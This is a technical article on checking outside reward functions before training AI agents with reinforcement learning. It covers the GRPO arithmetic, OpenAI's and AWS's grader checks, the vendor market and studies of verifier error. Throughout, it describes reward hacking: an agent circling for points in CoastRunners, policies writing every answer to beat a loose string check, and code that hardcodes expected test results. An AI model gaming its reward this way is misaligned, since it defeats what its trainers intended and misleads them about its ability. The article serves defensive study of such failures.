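# Validating third-party reward functions before using them to train AI agents

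## How an outside reward function enters the training of an AI agent

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a procedure called the reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Often the party that runs the training did not write the reward function. For example, a company may send its own scoring code to a fine-tuning service, or an AI laboratory may buy a simulated workplace from a vendor who also supplies the scoring rules. Validating a third-party reward function means finding out, before training, what it will actually reward.

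Most of these systems are language-model agents. An agent is a language model that can act as well as produce text, by running commands or clicking through a website, and that receives the result of each action before choosing the next. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, the simulated setting it acts in is the environment, and one complete attempt at a task is a rollout. The component that scores a rollout is the grader.

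### The training loop

In the kind of coding task that Barber and Denain describe in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the environment is a copy of a software repository from a moment when some of its tests fail, and the prompt asks the policy to fix the bug. The policy opens and edits files until it stops, and then the grader runs the tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt from the same starting point will usually go differently, and training depends on that variety. In *BLPO*, a paper on agent training, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected eight rollouts for every task, and a sample configuration from the training company Prime Intellect uses the same number.

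Next comes a comparison within the group. Recent methods for training agents often follow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *SAPO* (2026). Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight rollouts pass the tests and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing one has an advantage of about −0.58. The update makes the actions in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely, in proportion to the advantages. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model keep the policy from changing too abruptly. The loop then repeats with new tasks and the updated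 policy.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should do. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that dividing by the standard deviation has also made training steadier in practice.

The formula removes the absolute level of a third-party grader's scores, so a grader that gives 60 for failure and 100 for success produces exactly the same advantages as one that gives 0 and 1. The policy learns only from score differences within a group, and it learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. This is why the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the current model solves at least occasionally. Several of them named a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3 percent, or one success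 in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The advantage also applies to the attempt as a whole. As Chen and colleagues point out, this can reinforce the mistakes in a successful rollout and suppress the useful steps in a failed one. (Their own method adds finer comparisons between single actions for this reason.)

Rare successes get the largest advantages. If only one rollout in eight earns a 1, its advantage is about 2.65, well above the 1.73 of the earlier example. If that 1 is a false reward, a high score for an output that does not deserve it, the strongest signal in the group favours an unwanted output. No person checks the scores before they are used to update the model. The experiments of Chen and colleagues were small by the standards of the large laboratories, yet they produced 20,480 scored attempts over 160 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task.

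### What a reward function consists of

The simplest graders are a few lines of code. OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for customers who write their own, starts with a string check that returns 1 if the output matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A text-similarity grader gives partial credit for a close match, and a Python grader runs a scoring program the customer has written. Customers can also combine graders. In OpenAI's example, the policy must extract a name and an email address, and the score is the average of a fuzzy match on the name and an exact match on the email. An output with the wrong email can still score up to 0.5, so choosing this formula means deciding how much each field matters.

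A verifier is code that tests for correctness, for instance by running unit tests. Verifiers suit tasks with a checkable result, but even on those tasks they don't measure every difference in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

For work without a checkable result, such as a slide deck, the grader is usually a language model that grades the output using a rubric, a written marking scheme. A November 2026 report on the trade in training data, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of a vendor that hires management consultants and designers to write the rubric for a good PowerPoint presentation. A language model that writes out its judgement and then gives a score or a preference is called a generative reward model.

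Another kind of grader learns its standard from examples. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y₊* and rejected answer *y₋*, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 2 points between the answers corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the first is the better one. A score of 7 from such a reward model means nothing by itself. It has a meaning only beside the scores of other answers, and how far to trust the ranking depends on whether those answers resemble the pairs that people compared.

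### Reward hacking

An agent can earn a high score from any of these graders without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

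This story, usually told as one about careless specification, is also about an outside reward function. The game's designers wrote the scoring for human players, who mostly want to win the race regardless of points. OpenAI used the same scoring to train an agent that had no separate goal of winning.

### The supply routes

A customer of a fine-tuning service may supply the reward function. The customer provides tasks and a grader, and the service runs some checks and then runs the training loop on its own machines. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the grader is a Lambda function, a small program that the customer hosts in Amazon's cloud. It may call outside services or use another language model to score the output. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes grader options similar to OpenAI's, plus a preview feature,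 the endpoint grader, that sends each output to a remote address and receives a score. OpenAI is phasing out its own service. Its *Deprecations* page states that organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer start jobs from May 7, 2026, and that remaining customers lose the option on January 6, 2027.

Laboratories buy environments, which are typically copies of an application with tasks and graders. Some are more elaborate. Turing, a data company, has built a fictional pillow manufacturer with financial records, internal emails and office gossip (WOWO, *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*). Chetan Rane of Scale AI, another data company, told Kantrowitz (2026) that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning,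 Scale AI Says*).

Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people from vendors and laboratories, published around the start of 2026, give the best picture of this market, though most of the interviewees are anonymous and many have something to sell. A single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website cost around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost as much as $300,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter. Mechanize, a vendor, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. If that is roughly right, a laboratory that trains on a worthless task usually wastes more money on computation than on buying the task.

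Interviewees most consistently named robustness against reward hacking as essential. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A founder of one vendor said that achieving this takes many rounds of repair. Another complaint was about hastily made, AI-generated copies of websites that were full of bugs and useless for training. Vendors could find experts to write tasks, but found it harder to supervise them, including making sure that they did not have a language model do the work.

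ChinaTalk's report, published about ten months later, describes much the same problem under the name "RL slop", meaning environments with bugs, poor data, or a rubric that rewards the wrong behaviour. To avoid it, Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, assuming that those products are good. Relying on reputation in this way has some value, since another buyer may already have found the worst faults. But the value of an environment depends partly on how well its difficulty suits a particular model, and a stronger model may exploit a grader that an earlier one never learned to exploit.

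A team that can't afford vendors can start from public environments. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises more than 2,500 from its community. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that OpenEnv, an open project that provides a common tool for building environments, came under a committee in June 2026. The committee includes Nvidia, Hugging Face and the vendors Mercor and Fleet AI, so the commercial and open supply overlap.

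In the newest route, a language-model agent replaces the human buyer. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system in which the agent finds or writes the reward function for each prompt. The agent first decides whether its library already holds a suitable grader. If not, it may search Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a reward model, download it and write the code to run it. For mathematics and programming, it can instead write a verifier after considering up to five designs. Before adding a grader to the library, the system checks it. It analyses and runs code, and it compares the agent's description of a downloaded reward model with the model's own documentation.

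The open model Qwen3-8B's average score across tests of mathematics, coding, translation and conversation rose from 29.1 to 47.2, compared with 44.4 using reward functions that the researchers chose by hand. These averages call for some caution because GPT-5 both powered the agent and marked part of the tests. However, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers, the score rose from 32.0 to 93.7. The weak point is the documentation. Feng and colleagues assume that most of it is trustworthy, but they concede that somebody could exploit the system by writing a misleading description. Comparing a description with its source cannot detect that the source itself is false.

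### What changes when somebody else wrote it

The trainer may be unable to inspect the reward function. An endpoint grader can run on the supplier's machine and return only a number. A Lambda function may have readable code but still rely on an outside service to decide the score. A downloaded reward model's weights can be inspected, but there are billions of them and nobody can read them as rules.

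Suppliers seldom pass on the assumptions behind a reward function to the people who use it. In *RLAR*, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each of three publicly available reward models. GSM8K and a second mathematics set required different formats for the final answer, but the policy began to write every answer in the second set's format, and its GSM8K score fell from 32.0 to zero in all three cases. The reward models' scores did not reflect the format instruction, which the test enforced strictly. Nothing suggests that the reward models were bad at what they were built for. Suppliers, in turn, may not know how customers use their products. One vendor told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers used its environments for reinforcement learning or only to generate example solutions.

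Vendors and buyers also have different incentives. ChinaTalk observes that selling a finished environment a second time costs the vendor almost nothing, and that the environment loses value as models improve, so a vendor does best by selling to many customers quickly. An exclusive environment costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, according to both ChinaTalk and Barber and Denain. The chief executive of Halluminate, a vendor with nine employees, told Inc. Russia that four of the five large American closed-model laboratories are paying customers. A fault in one popular grader could therefore reach several laboratories at once. Vendors who hope for repeat orders do have a reason to fix faults, but the buyer pays for the computation that a bad task wastes.

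The customer of a fine-tuning service, by contrast, will use the resulting model, so it wants the grader to work. But a grader that works for the customer may reward behavior that the platform would refuse to train. The author of an open environment may have no stake in the training run.

Before training an agent on an outside reward function, developers need to answer four questions. Is the score correct, and does the same output always get the same score? Can the policy earn the score without doing the task? Is the function safe, both as code to run and in the behaviour it will teach? Is it fair, so that equally good outputs get equal scores? A good answer to one question is little evidence of good answers to the others. The CoastRunners score, for example, was an exact and repeatable count of targets hit, but the agent could earn a high score without finishing the race.

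## What training platforms check before a run

When a platform accepts a reward function as valid, it may have established only that the code runs. "Validated" can mean four different things. The weakest is that the function runs without crashing. It can also mean that the function returns numeric scores in the permitted range and format, or that it scores known cases as intended, with good answers above bad ones. The strongest is that the function still scores as intended during training, after the policy has had thousands of attempts to find what earns a high score.

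The large platforms mostly address the weaker claims. OpenAI gives customers tools to check that a grader runs and returns a valid score, and Amazon specifies the format a score must have. Both advise customers to test known cases themselves. Neither documents a pre-run test of whether a reward function will remain reliable during training. Such a test would be expensive to offer because it requires doing some of the training.

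### OpenAI's checks on the grader

OpenAI's service is closing, but it has the most detailed public documentation. A customer can make two calls before starting a job. The validate call takes a grader's definition. According to OpenAI's *Alpha*, the reference page for these calls, the response contains only that definition, so a pass appears to mean only that the definition is well formed. The run call takes a grader, a reference answer and one sample output, and scores the sample. It returns the reward, the separate scores of any combined graders, and eleven yes-or-no error flags. The flags distinguish, for example, a crash in the customer's Python code from an OpenAI server failure, and a judge model's refusal to answer from an answer the system couldn't parse.

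One of OpenAI's examples measures how closely two strings match. The reference answer is "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair" and the sample is "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear". The call returns a score, but it has no field for the score that the customer expected. A person has to decide whether an answer about a bear deserves part of the credit for an answer about hair. So the run call is a convenient way to test known cases, but the customer must supply the cases and know the right scores. (For model graders, OpenAI recommends using answers that experts have ranked.)

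OpenAI runs Python graders in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The source must be smaller than 256 kB, and the grader has no network access. Each execution can use at most two minutes, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space and two processor cores. These limits protect OpenAI's machines from the customer's code. Blocking network access also makes graders slightly more reliable, because a change in an outside service can't alter their scores. None of these limits restricts what the grader rewards. For example, the shortest grader in OpenAI's documentation meets all of them and returns 1.0 for every output.

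### How a bug becomes a training signal

OpenAI records a grade of 0 if a Python grader crashes or returns something other than a valid number, or if a judge model's answer is not a number. The training algorithm then receives the same signal for a grader failure as for a wrong answer.

Suppose four of eight rollouts solve a problem whose answer is 1,250, but two of those four write the number with a comma, which crashes the grader. The scores are two 1s and six 0s. Under GRPO's group comparison, the two correct answers with commas get an advantage of about −0.58, the same as the four wrong ones, and the update makes all six less likely. Here the policy learns to leave out the comma, which does little harm. But if the grader runs out of time on long programs, the policy learns to write short ones, even for tasks that need a long one. The average reward may rise throughout, because the policy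 is getting better at avoiding the failure.

The default score of 0 for a grader failure can also favour the policy. OpenAI lets customers choose the range of a judge model's scores, and one of its sample instructions tells the judge to return −1 if the inputs fail some condition. On that scale, a grader failure scores higher than a bad response. If seven rollouts receive −1 and the eighth makes the judge reply without a number, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single success among eight would get, and training would reinforce whatever made the judge omit the number.

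OpenAI publishes error counts and rates for each grader, and a job fails if a Python grader crashes often enough. But according to its guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company generally avoids failing a whole job unless an error is very serious, and a small share of unreadable outputs is normal, especially early on. The customer therefore has to watch the error rates and decide when they are too high, and by then the false zeros have already affected the policy.

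A platform could instead leave failed rollouts out of the update, or run them again. By default, the agent-training service in SageMaker AI, AWS's machine-learning platform, counts a rollout as failed after 600 seconds and retries failed rollouts up to three times. Retrying helps with a temporary outage, but not with code that fails on the same kind of output every time.

### Screening of the data and the finished model

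OpenAI automatically screens training and test files before a job can use them. After training, it assesses the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and if too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. It also screens snapshots from paused jobs for safety. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe a similar review of what the grader rewards.

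Testing the trained model makes some sense, because a harmful reward function does most of its damage through the model it produces, and the test may catch harm that a reader of the code would have missed. However, the 13 categories are for content moderation and cover problems such as hateful or violent text. None of them covers a coding model that has learned to pass unit tests by writing the expected results directly into its programs. The test also comes after the customer has paid for the training.

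OpenAI is phasing out this system. According to its current schedule, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start new jobs since July 2, 2026, and the January cut-off for everyone else still stands. Reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already, because it supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026. The evaluation dashboard, where customers could read graded outputs and see whether a grader was too lenient or too harsh, was due to close on November 30. Fireworks, another provider, has also retired its managed reinforcement fine-tuning.

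The shutdowns also affect the graders. OpenAI's documentation lists nine models that can serve as judges, and the company has scheduled all nine to be shut down between October 2026 and mid-January 2027. A customer who switches judges has a different reward function, even with the same rubric, so the earlier test results do not carry over.

### Amazon's services

Amazon offers reinforcement learning through several services, all of which leave the scoring to the customer. On Bedrock, the customer's Lambda function returns an overall score for each output and can add a list of separate metrics. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers training Amazon's own Nova models can instead choose a judge model and write its instructions, and the console turns these into a Lambda function. AWS advises customers to give the best answer a clearly higher score and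 to keep scores "normalized and non-exploitable", but it doesn't describe a test for either. AWS says Bedrock automatically validates the training dataset, but this doesn't check the scoring.

SageMaker AI has a dry-run option that performs the platform's validations without starting a job. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge SDK* lists these as permissions, compute and dataset, but not the reward function. AWS's *RFT evaluation*, a guide to scoring a model with a custom reward function, warns that a job will fail if the Lambda function's name does not contain "SageMaker", but this requirement would not catch a function that scores incorrectly.

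AWS recommends the more important checks but leaves customers to run them. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* recommends starting with 100 to 200 examples to confirm that the reward function is correct before scaling up. If a language model acts as judge, the customer should compare its judgements with those of human evaluators on representative samples, and the judge should agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. The same page warns that a Lambda function stops after three seconds by default, which is too short for a call to a judge model. A customer who doesn't raise the limit may get no usable scores, even if the grading instructions are excellent.

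Nova Forge, a paid subscription for customers with more advanced needs, leaves still more of the process to the customer. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a setup in which the customer's own infrastructure runs the whole multi-turn conversation, calls the reward function and sends completed rollouts to Amazon's trainer. The trainer can confirm that it received a score, but it can't independently check how the customer's code produced it.

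AWS's own engineers found out how badly this can go, and published the case in AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026). They wanted to teach the model Nova Lite 2.0 to ask questions before writing code. In each of 500 tasks the model received a vague request, while a simulated user held the full specification and revealed a detail only when asked. The attempt ended when the model committed to a program. The reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

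| Part of the reward | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.0 | Share of hidden unit tests passed |
| Asking before coding | 0.6 | 1 for asking on the first turn, 0.6 for asking later, otherwise 0; the model must also commit to code |
| Guessing at once | 0.4 | −1 if the first turn is code |
| Repetition | 0.2 | −0.5 if the last two turns are nearly the same |

During training, the rate of clarifying questions rose from about 34 to 96 percent, and the overall curves looked healthy. But the code hardly improved, because the correctness scorer returned the same value on every rollout. According to AWS, this usually happens when the scorer never runs the model's program and so returns 0 each time. A failed import or a mismatched function name can cause this.

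Checking that the scores were legal and that the reward function ran would not have caught the fault, because 0 is a legal score and the function as a whole kept running. The constant 0 cancelled out in the group comparison, so the part with the largest weight had no influence. Running one program known to be correct through the scorer would probably have exposed the fault before training. AWS recommends tracking how much each part of the reward varies within a group during training. A spread of 0 means that the agent is learning nothing from that part, whatever the cause, while an average of 0 might just mean that the tasks are hard.

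Known cases can also show which behaviors a working formula rewards. With the weights above, a rollout that asks first and then writes code that fails every test scores 0.6, the same as a rollout that guesses at once and passes every test (1.0 minus 0.4). Equal scores may be acceptable when the aim is to teach the agent to ask, but a customer who mainly wants working code would probably want to know about them before the run.

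An earlier version of the same reward shows that a reward function can score known cases correctly and still fail in training. It gave the bonus for asking only if the final code passed the tests, and it added a bonus for short conversations. It sensibly ranked a model that asks and then succeeds well above one that guesses and fails. But correct code was so rare that the policy almost never got the asking bonus, while any rollout could get the bonus for brevity. The policy settled on guessing on the first turn, all the rollouts came to look alike, and learning stopped. A test on a few finished conversations could easily have missed this, because it wouldn't have shown which scores the policy could reach from where it started.

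### What the "validation dataset" tests

Fine-tuning services ask for a validation dataset, which is a set of tasks that the service keeps out of training. The policy periodically attempts these tasks, and the customer's own grader scores the attempts. This tests the policy and assumes that the grader is right, so it doesn't test the reward function.

If the training reward rises while the reward on separate validation tasks falls, the policy has probably learned peculiarities of the training tasks that do not help on new ones. But a policy can usually exploit a weakness in the grader on new tasks too, so the validation reward may not reveal it. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the grader requires an exact match. Suppose a customer instead used one of OpenAI's looser string checks, which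 gives 1 to any output that contains the reference answer. A policy that wrote all three answers every time would score 1 on every training and validation question.

OpenAI also saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at each validation step and kept the three with the highest average validation reward. If the grader has a weakness, these may be the three that exploit it most, and an earlier checkpoint that still did the task may be lost. OpenAI warns that high scores may come from reward hacking and tells customers to inspect the model's behaviour on representative prompts before deploying it.

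The circularity is harder to notice in AWS's evaluation guide. AWS recommends the procedure for validating that a final model meets the customer's requirements, but the service reports scores from the customer's own reward function without modifying them. AWS's general guidelines label a score between 0.8 and 1.0 "Excellent", with the recommended action "Model ready for deployment". AWS adds that customers should define their own thresholds, but a stricter threshold doesn't help if the scores are wrong, as with the function that returns 1.0 for every output and so rates every model "Excellent".

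AWS's advice for training agents is more careful. Its *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends an external evaluation because an agent with more ways to act has more ways to satisfy the reward without doing the task. The multi-turn service, which AWS announced in *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), records each agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and their results. Customers can therefore read what the agent did to earn a score, which they can't learn from an average reward.

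### What each level of access allows

How much a trainer or platform can check depends on whether the supplier provides source code, a reward model's weights, or only the address of a remote endpoint.

| Check | Source code | Model weights only | Remote endpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the scoring rule | Yes | No | No |
| Score known cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the supplier permits it |
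| Run it cut off from the network | Yes, unless it calls an outside service | Yes | No |
| Confirm that it has not changed | Compare the files | Compare the files | Repeat earlier tests |
| Look for undeserved high scores | Read the code and try outputs | Try outputs, with the weights as a guide | Try outputs |

The main advantage of having the source code is that a reader can see what happens in cases nobody thought to test. If a grader gives full marks whenever the reference answer is missing, testing it on 200 ordinary answers may never reveal the flaw, but a careful reader will probably spot the line. The code may be only part of the reward function, so the reader also needs the unit tests, the reference answers and any rubric. If the code calls a judge model, the reader can see the prompt but still can't tell from the code how the model will respond.

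A trainer who has only a reward model's weights can keep that exact version and run it as often as the budget allows. The trainer can learn about the model only by trying inputs, so it matters a lot that those inputs resemble what the policy will write.

Tests of a remote endpoint, such as the one in Microsoft's preview feature, show only how the function behaved on the day of the test. The supplier may later fix a bug or switch to a newer judge model without telling anyone. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test questions and treat them differently. Platforms can partly address these problems by mixing known cases in with the real rollouts throughout training and checking whether the scores for those cases change. This catches only changes that affect the chosen cases.

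Platforms also differ in how much of the grader they can see. OpenAI received the source code of its customers' Python graders and could have inspected it. Amazon's training service calls a Lambda function in the customer's account and gets back scores, and in the Nova Forge setup the rollouts arrive already scored. A platform with less access can reasonably promise less, but any platform could require each customer to submit a few answers with their intended scores, and refuse to start the job if the grader got them wrong. Neither OpenAI nor AWS documents such a requirement, although testing the grader on a single correct program would probably have stopped AWS's own run.

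## Whether the score is right and repeatable

A reliable grader is both repeatable and accurate, and a trainer needs to check these separately. A grader is repeatable if it gives the same output the same score every time, and accurate if its score matches a trusted judgement of the output, such as an expert's verdict. The correctness scorer in AWS's run was repeatable but useless, because it returned the same value for every program.

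*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports on a checker for mathematics answers whose scores are repeatable but sometimes wrong. The checker allows a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it correctly rejects 501 when the answer is 500 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, it accepted every off-by-one answer from 10,000 upwards and none below. Running it twice would never reveal the fault. Repeatability is easier to test than accuracy because the tester doesn't need to know the right score.

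### Repeatability

A program that grades an agent task often won't return the same score every time, because grading may involve installing packages, starting services and running a test suite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives repeatability as a reason to prefer programs to learned reward models, which is sound for simple programs such as one that compares two strings.

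Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. According to research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026), 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects are flaky. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) lists common causes, including dependence on the time, the order in which tests run, or an outside website. The paper's project needed repeatable tasks, and it filtered out 166 candidates (6.8 percent) from SWE-Gym, an open collection of software tasks. For tests that make web requests, it recorded the responses once and replayed them during training.

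Some failures take longer to appear, so two runs on the same afternoon wouldn't catch them. For example, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) mentions that some graders in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use computers, broke when websites changed.

An environment can also fail to reset fully between attempts, so that the agent is rewarded or punished for things it didn't do in the current attempt. Auriel W, a practitioner who has worked on Google's Gemini models, describes this fault in the June 2026 post *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. Rescoring a saved output won't expose it, so the trainer has to replay whole attempts, preferably in a different order.

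### False and missed rewards

A grader that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure can give a 1 to a wrong answer (a false reward) or a 0 to a right one (a missed reward). Research papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives. How much a given error rate matters depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose an agent solves 5 percent of its tasks, and the verifier passes 2 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The verifier rewards 45 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones, so about 30 percent of its rewards go to wrong answers.

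If the agent solved half its tasks, the same verifier would reward 450 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of the rewards would be false. If the agent solved 2 percent of its tasks, a rate some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accept as a minimum, more than half the rewards would be false. A supplier who tested the verifier with a strong model could therefore honestly report a figure that misleads a buyer with a weaker model.

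Because GRPO compares attempts within a group, even a rare false reward can strongly affect training. If all eight attempts at a task fail but the verifier passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it were the only real success, and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

This sounds worse than it always is. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, explain why training can survive many such mistakes. In the example above, a right answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.02. The difference, usually called J, is

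J = 1 − false-reward rate − missed-reward rate = 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.88

If the errors are random, the false rewards go to different kinds of wrong answer each time and mostly cancel out, while right answers keep becoming more likely. In theory, the agent learns more slowly when J is positive, doesn't learn when it is 0, and collapses when it is negative. The 19 false rewards therefore matter most if they share a feature that the agent could learn to produce.

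### How often verifiers are wrong

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample. The researchers ran three popular checkers on the answers from one strong model. More than 99 percent of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers rejected 14 percent of the right answers. Hand-written rules can easily miss, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers, so a checker that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for a stronger one.

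In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a checker had marked wrong. Both models judged 38.5 percent of the answers to be right, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The 38.5 percent is not directly comparable with the 14 percent that Huang and colleagues found, because it is the share of rejected answers that were right, while theirs is the share of right answers that were rejected. Anyone comparing two suppliers' error rates should first check what each is a percentage of.

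Xin's method needs no labels. It rewrites a reference answer in ways that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, and counts how often the checker rejects the result. It also changes the value and counts how often the checker accepts the wrong answer. The four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the harmless rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9 percent of these rewrites, so the library's name alone doesn't identify the reward function. With the library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for a real training run. But the test takes few resources, and a buyer can run it on any checker that accepts test inputs.

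Unit tests for code more often err by accepting wrong answers, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program might do. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, passed 15.3 percent of the base-model programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set had faults too.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4 percent of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because tasks with such tests look hard and are therefore more likely to be in a sample of hard tasks.

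A language model can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss, but it tends to accept too many wrong ones. In a comparison reported by Gupta and Joshi, a model-based verifier passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. A common compromise is to consult the model only when the rules reject an answer, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) calls an appeal. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98 percent of accepted answers were still right.

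### What the errors cost in training

Marking right answers wrong mostly wastes training effort. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker found no right answer in about half of the groups of answers, when only about 35 percent actually had none. The other 15 percent or so contained a right answer the model could have learned from, but the checker scored them as complete failures.

The researchers then added TinyV, a small language model that reviews the checker's rejections, and the trained model's average score on four tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Nearly all of this gain came from a test they had built themselves from hard-to-verify answers, and the average on the other three rose by only about 0.2 points. But they marked those three with the old checker, which may have rejected some of the improved model's right answers. Huang and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Adding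 a model to review rejections raised the average on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about 26 percent.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the title of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), suggests that false rewards matter little too. They trained a model on the MBPP exercises and, in the main experiment, inverted all the test results for each group of attempts with probability *p*. Even at *p* = 0.3, the model lost only about 2 points on average. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average update is (1 − 2*p*) times what it should be. At *p* = 0.3, it is 40 percent as strong but still in the right direction.

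I would not infer from this that a buyer can ignore a 30 percent error rate.

The confidence intervals are wide, and the experiment redrew the errors each time a task came up, so no error lasted long enough for the model to learn it. When a small language model (4 billion parameters) judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for training on the true test results. That was a single run, but its errors were more realistic.

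*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compared different kinds of verifier error on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. Random errors only delayed learning. Failing to reward correct answers in a particular format also only delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format and then improved normally. Rewarding near misses did lasting damage. By about step 50, the verifier was rewarding almost every attempt, and the model stopped improving well short of what it could have achieved.

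They also found that performance could collapse when the verifier's errors were lopsided around the right answer. Symmetrical errors only kept performance from improving, even though that verifier accepted more wrong answers. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for examples of the grader's mistakes as well as their rate, and look for what the false rewards have in common.

The evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies of verifier error in agent tasks, so applying these results to agents is partly guesswork.

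### Broken tasks

Sometimes the task itself is flawed. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to set up a service for uploading training logs, using a supplied server. The server accepted a file only in a form field named "file", but the verifier sent the file without a form and required the server to accept it. The agent did sound work and passed three of the four tests, but its reward was 0. It could probably have earned a 1 only by altering or working around that server.

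Faults like this are common in open environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tasks with empty problem statements in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K, another collection, that lacked programs they needed. The environments used for *Avalon-M1* had been audited before training, but they still received 305 fixes across 114 repositories during the run.

An unsolvable task wastes computation if every attempt scores 0. It does more harm if the verifier sometimes rewards failed attempts, because then every reward is false. At the 2 percent false-reward rate from the earlier example, about 15 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one false reward (1 − 0.98⁸). The agent would learn nothing from the other groups, so anything it learned from this task would come from false rewards.

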